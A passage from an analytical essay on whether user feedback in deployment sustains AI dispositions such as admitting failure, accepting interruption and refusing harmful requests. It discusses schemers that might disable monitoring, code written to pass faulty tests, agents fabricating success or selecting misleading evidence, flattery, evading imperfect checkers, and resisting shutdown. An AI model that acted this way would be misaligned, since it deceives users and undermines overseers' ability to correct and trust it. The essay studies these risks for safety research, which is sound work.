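Matching is also the best rule only when all copies face the same outcome. In the 80/20 case, if a single draw determines the rewarded action for every copy half the time, and each copy otherwise faces an independent draw, the best share for the more often rewarded action is about 88 percent. If the draw is shared one time in ten, the best share is 97 percent. If it is never shared, the best share is 100 percent, because a large lineage no longer risks losing everything at once. A new app store rule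 might affect every copy of an assistant together, but users mostly judge only their own conversations. Much ordinary deployment is therefore closer to the conditions that favor always doing what most users reward.

Matching is also a poor account of good conduct. If 5 percent of users reward an assistant for revealing other people's medical records, the matching policy reveals them 5 percent of the time. Where people are evenly divided, it treats half of them one way and half the other. Asking what they want would often be better, but the model has no action for asking. The model also assumes that the agent observes the true reward, so it leaves out mistaken rewards, as when users thank a chatbot for a booking it never made. Brennan and colleagues say clearly that p measures what the environment rewards, not what people ought to value.

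### When good conduct has a price

In the socialization model, the environment sometimes rewards conduct directly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider a harder case, in which helping people uses resources that an AI lineage could have spent making more copies. They find that selection favors such help only if people can direct their support toward the copies that provide it. If people support helpful and selfish copies equally, helping disappears, however much everyone gains from it.

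Support after a failure can be enough for selection to favor helping. Suppose a breakdown affects every copy in 5 percent of generations, helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources, and people restore all the copies that helped and no others. The fastest-growing lineage then helps half the time, as a kind of insurance. But if the lineage can restore itself even 53 percent as well as people can, the favored amount of help drops to zero.

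Penalties, which seem a simpler solution, work only within limits if evaluators make mistakes. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, faking help reduces it by 15 percent, and evaluators misjudge one copy in ten. A penalty that removes 30 percent of the offspring of any copy judged selfish favors real help. A 90 percent penalty favors faking, because misjudged honest copies lose so much that honesty yields an average of 82 percent of normal growth, while faking yields 85 percent.

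When the penalties end, helping fades unless something else supports it, as token-trained behavior does on a ward without tokens. If helpful AIs produce 5 percent fewer copies per generation than selfish ones, and people no longer favor the copies that help, the ratio of helpful to selfish copies falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 generations. Lo and Zhao treat 50 AI generations as roughly one human generation. They offer thresholds like these as theoretical conditions, since nobody has measured the quantities involved.

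### The same behavior from different motives

These calculations track what copies do but not why they do it, which matters if a system later has options it lacked in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) address this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which models what training selects inside an AI. The model's basic unit is a cognitive pattern, meaning any computation in the AI that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces leads training or the developers to keep the pattern. Some patterns are motivations in the loose sense that they favor actions expected to bring about a certain outcome.

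Suppose a coding assistant's training rewards it for passing tests and pleasing a grader. Three kinds of AI would do both: one that aims at reward itself, a schemer, and a patchwork of narrower drives, with one drive for passing tests and another for sounding agreeable. Mallen and Shlegeris define a schemer as an AI that wants influence in deployment as a means to some later goal, such as long-term power. If all three produce the behavior that earns the most reward, selection on behavior favors them equally. They may still behave differently in deployment. The patchwork might carry on much as before, while the schemer might disable the systems that monitor it.

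The motive the developers intended can be at a disadvantage. If a test contains an error, an assistant that tries to write correct code will fail it, while one that tries only to pass will write whatever the faulty test accepts. As an invented example, suppose the intended motive earns 1 percent less than the alternative in each round of selection, and these losses compound. After 100 rounds, its influence relative to the alternative would fall to 37 percent of its starting level.

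In practice, selection is less thorough than that. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many models probably finish training without discovering tricks that would have earned more reward, and their behavior stays close to what they learned earlier from human text. Predictions therefore depend heavily on which motives are likely to form. One argument for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A commenter on the post objected that counting goals proves nothing without evidence about which motives neural networks tend to develop. Mallen and Shlegeris's model can also describe any behavior as the product of some set of motivations, so it rules out little until someone specifies those tendencies.

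A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the original left out the system's own reflection, which may be the main influence on AI motives. It also predicts that motives will change during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. An assistant deployed with the intended motive could then lose that motive without any retraining.

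Developers can learn something about an AI's motives by changing which behavior they reward. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that aims at reward should accept, even if the developers will then try to train that tendency out. An AI with the intended motive should decline, but so should a capable schemer, because accepting would put its deployment at risk.

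## What would count as an AI disposition that deployment sustains?

Training can give an AI system a disposition, such as a stable tendency to admit when a task has failed. Users may then reward that tendency, ignore it or punish it. The criterion below is an original proposal that adapts Baer and Wolf's behavioral trap to AI systems, and nobody has tested it yet. Deployment sustains a disposition if four conditions hold:

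1. The system shows the disposition often enough for it to have consequences.
2. The deployment signal favors the disposition over the realistic alternatives.
3. Small departures from the disposition shrink after the training rewards stop.
4. The system does not bring this about by manipulating the signal.

Whether a disposition appears often enough for deployment to sustain it depends partly on how many people use the system. Suppose an assistant fails at 5 percent of its tasks and users rate 2 percent of its answers. If it handles 1,000 tasks a day, it gets about one rating a day for how it reports a failure. A private copy that handles 20 tasks a day and learns only from its owner gets one such rating about every 50 days.

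The realistic alternatives are the other things the system could do in the same situation. After a failed task, it can admit the failure, conceal it or write something vague. Users would have preferred a success, but that is no longer possible.

The third condition corresponds to the stable level in the example of the child learning to play with others, where a child who plays slightly less than usual returns to that level. The fourth is necessary because flattery can meet the other three. A chatbot can flatter people constantly and get good ratings for it, and if it became blunt, updates based on those ratings would soon make it flatter people again. The fourth condition rules out dispositions that win approval by making users worse judges of the work. A disposition that meets all four can still be bad, because people can judge a system's behavior accurately and reward something harmful.

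### When does admitting failure pay?

Suppose users approve of 40 percent of honest reports of failure. They approve of 70 percent of concealed failures that they don't detect, and 5 percent of those they do. If d is the share of concealed failures that users detect, the approval rate for concealment is

0.70(1 − d) + 0.05d = 0.70 − 0.65d

Honesty does better when this is below 0.40, which requires d to be above 0.30/0.65, or about 46 percent.

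| Concealed failures that users detect | Approval of concealed failures | Approval of honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 40% |
| 40% | 44% | 40% |
| 60% | 31% | 40% |
| 80% | 18% | 40% |

Making work easier to check can therefore make honest reports earn more approval than reports that conceal failures. If a coding tool attaches the full test results to every report, detection might rise from 40 to 60 percent, and honest reports would go from 4 points behind in approval to 9 points ahead. Users may also think better of an honest report if they can see which parts of the work succeeded. If their approval of honest reports rises to 50 percent, the detection rate above which honesty earns more approval falls to 31 percent. The tool should attach the results automatically, because a model that conceals failures could otherwise leave them out.

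Detection also matters only if it comes before the rating. If 60 percent of users discover a concealed failure but half of them do so after rating the answer, only 30 percent discover it in time, and concealment gets more approval than honesty, at about 51 percent. A vague report could get more approval than either. If 45 percent of users approve of being told that the work is "mostly done", the signal favors the vague report over the honest one however carefully users check.

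Users may also check less as they come to trust the assistant. Suppose detection is 55 percent when the assistant admits half of its failures, but falls steadily to 30 percent when it admits all of them. The assistant then settles at admitting about 68 percent of its failures, where detection is 46 percent. It returns to this level after small departures, but it still conceals almost a third of its failures there. Automatic test results would help because they don't depend on the user staying suspicious.

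*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the real figures. In its experiment, 180 people used a simulated assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the stated requirements. People noticed the specific error in 40 to 50 percent of faulty answers. Those who later said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty paragraph 24 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for those who only suspected a problem and 92 percent for those who noticed nothing.

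If 24 and 92 percent replaced the invented 5 and 70, honesty would need a detection rate above 76 percent. The comparison is loose, because accepting a bad recommendation is not the same as rating an answer that conceals a failure. But it suggests that the invented figures may understate the detection rate honesty needs.

### Six dispositions

The table applies the criterion to six dispositions. Most studies measure what AI systems do, and few measure how users' reactions would change it, so the direction of that change often has to be inferred.

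| Disposition | Who sees the consequence, and how soon | Likely push | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that passes tests | Test software, in seconds; users, when they run the code; maintainers, perhaps months later | Strongly toward passing tests, less toward correct code | Mostly evidence |
| Asking clarifying questions | The user, at once; any benefit appears with the finished work | Toward asking, sometimes too often | Mixed evidence |
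| Reporting failure | The user, on reading the report; a concealed failure may surface later or never | Against, where work is hard to check | Evidence on false reports, reasoning on the push |
| Disagreeing with a user | The user, at once; who was right may take weeks to emerge | Probably against | Mostly reasoning |
| Refusing harmful requests | The person asking, at once; possible victims, later or never | Against | Reasoning |
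| Accepting interruption | The user, at once | Toward in ordinary use, against if only finished tasks count | Reasoning |

Writing code that passes tests comes closest to meeting the criterion, because agents write code constantly and tests give immediate feedback. But code can pass tests without being correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages, agents stopped when their own tests passed, but passing those tests was a weak predictor of passing the hidden ones.

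Users' decisions to keep code are also an imperfect signal. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. When agents wrote nearly all of the final code, users kept 65 percent of the agents' code, compared with 56 percent when people and agents wrote it together. Yet code written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users were not discarding code in proportion to its flaws.

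Clarifying questions were rare in those sessions. Claude Code, the most common agent, asked one in about 3 percent of turns, while users objected to or corrected its work after about 46 percent of their prompts. Some of those corrections might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first. Users may well reward asking, since Zheng and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied when the assistant asked questions. But training can also make a model ask too many. Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions to avoid penalties for risky edits. Its users typically react within an hour of an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues, but the reward never penalized further questions, however many the model asked. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a better-designed reward, for questions that affect the task and that users can answer. A small model trained this way matched GPT-5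 while asking 41 percent fewer questions.

Agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the SWE-chat sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported full completion on 52 percent of the steps they failed and 73 percent of those they passed. If half of all steps fail, a report of full completion raises the chance that the step succeeded from 50 percent to only 58 percent. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents fabricated success in 26 percent of failed runs, starting at the point where they could no longer recover.

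Users punish false reports that they detect. Yang and colleagues examined cases where an agent admitted a false claim after a user challenged it. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages about the problem, compared with 18 percent of messages from other sessions. Excluding the first challenges, which came before any admission, the share was still 31 percent. Correction also depends on users. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found that 91 percent of visible resolutions required the user to correct the agent explicitly. These figures cover only problems that users objected to, so they don't measure how often a false report went unnoticed and earned approval.

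The GPT-4o episode suggests that user ratings can discourage a model from disagreeing when it should, but it did not isolate their effect. An entrepreneur who hears from an assistant that a business plan loses money on every sale is disappointed right away, and may not learn until the next year that the assistant was right. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in which good conduct has a drawback. In one, a user defends flawed business figures by citing experience at a startup accelerator, and a model passes if it maintains its criticism. The models' average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5. The benchmark can measure whether a model disagrees when it should, but not whether real users reward it for doing so.

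Refusing harmful requests has the least support from users. Someone who asks for help with a scam gains nothing from a refusal, and the people the refusal protects never learn of the conversation, so they can't rate it. A public scandal could still favor refusal, because developers might withdraw a model that had helped with a crime. But this pressure comes from developers choosing which model to keep, and only after serious harm.

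Deployment seems better able to sustain a disposition to accept interruption, because interruptions are common. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns. The stop button halts the program whatever the model's disposition, so an interruption tests only what the model does next. Users would presumably be annoyed if it resumed the work they had just stopped. But if the developers' signal counts only finished tasks, it treats every accepted interruption as a failure. Users can't reward a model for accepting a permanent shutdown, because there is no next turn.

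### Helping users check, or winning their approval

Children who learn recruitment show a teacher their work and ask how they are doing. An AI assistant can do the equivalent by making good work easy to verify, for example by including the full test output and saying what it has not checked. It can also just seek approval, by cheerfully announcing success or asking for a thumbs-up before the user has run the code.

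Helping users check work becomes soliciting approval when it raises approval of bad work as much as approval of good work. By this standard, even a sensible clarifying question can count as soliciting approval. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants accepted 61 percent of correct answers and 39 percent of faulty ones when the assistant asked no questions, and 76 and 52 percent when it asked two questions first. The questions raised acceptance of both, but the gap grew only from 22 to 24 points, so they hardly helped people tell correct answers from faulty ones.

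Participants also spent less time reading answers when the assistant had asked questions first, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. They were more likely to accept a faulty answer if the error was in a part the assistant had asked about. The questions were genuine, and the answers followed the preferences people had expressed. But being asked about installation seems to have made people less likely to notice that the lock would arrive a week too late.

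Evidence can also mislead if the assistant selects it. One agent that Yang and colleagues describe filtered a code checker's output down to a line that listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean." The line was genuine, but it showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin in isolation and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a report should state what the test covered and that startup in the real program still needs checking.

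The preschoolers in the 1978 recruitment study learned to judge their own work before asking about it. Coding agents often lack this skill. In *FeatureArc*, after a stage had failed, the agent never noticed the earlier error in 95 percent of cases. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, 10 to 25 percent of the time, but reported the failure honestly when the tool's response clearly indicated it. Adding one sentence about failure to the agent's instructions reduced dishonest answers about tenfold. Some false reports therefore come from agents not knowing they have failed, a problem that user ratings are slow to fix.

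An automatic checker could do some of the checking that users skip. Yang and colleagues built one that compares each claim with the record of the agent's work. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the faithful ones. At that detection rate, users in the invented example would approve only about 13 percent of concealed failures, if they saw and believed the warnings. But Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect checker may learn to evade it. They also recommend scoring the report separately from the task, and comparing honest reports with both exaggerated and overcautious ones. Otherwise, a model can avoid false claims by saying very little.

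### A test with several copies

To test the criterion, developers could train a model to report its failures, stop rewarding it for this, and then make three copies. One copy would keep learning from users' reactions. Another would receive the same number of updates, but with the reactions randomly reassigned among its conversations. The third would receive no updates.

The developers would then weaken the disposition by the same amount in every copy. A short round of further training might reduce the share of failures that the model reports honestly from 90 to 75 percent. Suppose that a month later the copy learning from users is back at 87 percent, the copy with shuffled reactions is at 78 and the copy without updates is still at 75. Of the 12 points the first copy recovered, three would probably have returned with further training of any kind. The other nine depend on the link between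 what the model did and how users reacted, a kind of link that studies of children seldom vary.

Repeating the test with larger departures would show whether there is a threshold below which honesty does not recover. To check for manipulation, developers should include tasks whose true results they know, and keep those results out of the updates. If users' approval recovers but the reports on these tasks remain false, the model has learned to please its users without becoming honest. A version of the test that weakens a model's refusal of dangerous requests would need simulated users, because developers should not release such a model to the public. Simulated users may not react as real people do.

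In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated environments and measured how each feature changed the rate at which 23 models did things people would disapprove of. They argue that these changes are more informative than absolute rates. A model that resists shutdown in one scenario may be acting to preserve itself, or it may be responding to some peculiarity of the scenario. Adding and removing the threat of shutdown helps to separate the two explanations. Developers could apply the same method to the test with copies by varying whether users see the test output. If honesty returns faster when users see it, detection is probably part of the reason.

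Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against circular analysis. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misbehavior will probably decrease even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers started from an unusually bad case. Developers should therefore choose their tasks before they know which ones show a recovery. They should also give every copy the same instructions, since instructions had some of the largest effects on the models' behavior.

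### Measuring drift

A test of this kind needs a way to detect modest changes in a disposition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) presents one. Kaplan used two small models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. One set of 30 questions tested whether a model would turn down resources or powers it didn't need, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six wordings. A third set contained 35 harmful requests. Another AI model classified the answers.

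Kaplan first checked how much the readings varied when nothing had changed, by having every version of the models answer every question twice. On the questions about self-interest, the difference between the two readings was statistically significant in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance with a 5 percent error rate. With 30 questions, the smallest change the method could usually detect was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the disposition. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from variability in the models' answers, so adding questions would help more than using a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

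Kaplan then trained the models further on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table gives the change in how often Qwen turned down unneeded resources or powers, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
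| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model looked almost unaffected until most of its training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights showed a large change. In a separate run with 75 percent harmful data, about 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, reduced the change from 21 points to 5. The reasoning did not seem to hide bad intentions, since it was about as well aligned as the answers. Kaplan suggests that the extra training mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect again.

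Developers who run the test with copies should therefore measure each copy with reasoning on and off. Otherwise, they might conclude that deployment had restored a disposition when someone had only given the model more time to reason. They also need to start with a fairly large departure. A 15-point drop is detectable in most of Kaplan's comparisons, but tracking its recovery to within 5 points on the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions. Kaplan studied only two small models, and only changes made by deliberate training, so we don't yet know how well the instrument tracks drift caused by ordinary use.

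### Support from inside the system

A disposition could also recover because the system helps people restore it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a corrigible system as one that helps people find and correct their mistakes in building it, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. Such a system doesn't have to share its overseers' preferences exactly. Even with a rough understanding of those preferences, it can predict that its overseers would want it to understand them better and would not want it to deceive them, so it would help them correct it and build better successors.

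Christiano concludes that corrigibility has "a broad basin of attraction", meaning that many imperfect starting points lead to acceptable results. If he is right, small missteps in guiding a system would correct themselves.

Under the proposed criterion, users' reactions correct the system, which need not have any preference about being corrected. Christiano's account relies instead on the system's own preferences, so correction can work even when users notice nothing wrong. In Kongsilp's simulations, some customers thanked the assistant for tasks that had failed. These customers could not have corrected it, but a corrigible assistant would have told them, or its developers, that the thanks were a mistake. To detect this kind of support, the test would need a fourth copy that does not learn from users but can report problems to developers, who then act on its reports.

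The two kinds of support can also conflict. If users dislike hearing about failures, updates based on their reactions could gradually make a corrigible system less forthcoming about them. Christiano expects a corrigible system to resist drift only while the drift is too small to disrupt its corrigibility. He also accepts in the essay that some small changes could lead a system away from corrigibility, and that corrigibility learned from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations.

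*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* develops this last objection with the example of a shipbuilder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. The builder finds and fixes leaks and poor handling. Once the ship passes every test, further tests on the lake give the builder no more information about how it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. In the same way, developers can fix the faults they see in an AI system without finding those that appear only when it has more control or has thought longer about its goals. Training against each visible fault may also teach the system to pass the tests while leaving the cause of the fault in place.

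The essay grants that better testing improves the odds somewhat, so the disagreement is largely about how many serious faults show up early enough to fix. The objection applies at least as strongly to support from users, who can react only to faults they come across. Neither kind of support gives much reason to expect recovery from a large departure.

### Rewards worth keeping

Ayllon and Azrin would have dropped a behavior that nobody outside the ward would reinforce. Developers can't sensibly drop the refusal of harmful requests, so they need to keep rewarding it for as long as they update the model. If they are sure a particular request is never acceptable, they could build in a prohibition instead, but many requests require judgment.

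Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. When Kaplan trained the models only on correct medical advice, the share of harmful requests they refused fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and with only 35 requests the figures are rough, but they agree with earlier research on harmless training data. A company that customizes a model for a clinic may therefore need to include examples of refusal in the training data, even if no patient ever asks for anything dangerous.

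A permanent reward can work without covering every case. Suppose that people who make harmful requests approve of 10 percent of refusals and 80 percent of harmful answers. When a checker flags a request as harmful, developers replace the user's rating with a score of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. Always refusing harmful requests then scores higher on average than always complying if the checker flags more than about 41 percent of them.

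This assumes that the model can't tell which requests the checker will miss. If the checker recognizes 90 percent of harmful requests and the model can tell which ones, refusing those and complying with the rest earns an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for refusing them all. A permanent reward therefore needs regular maintenance, because people who want harmful answers will keep rephrasing their requests, and a checker built for older wording may miss the new versions.
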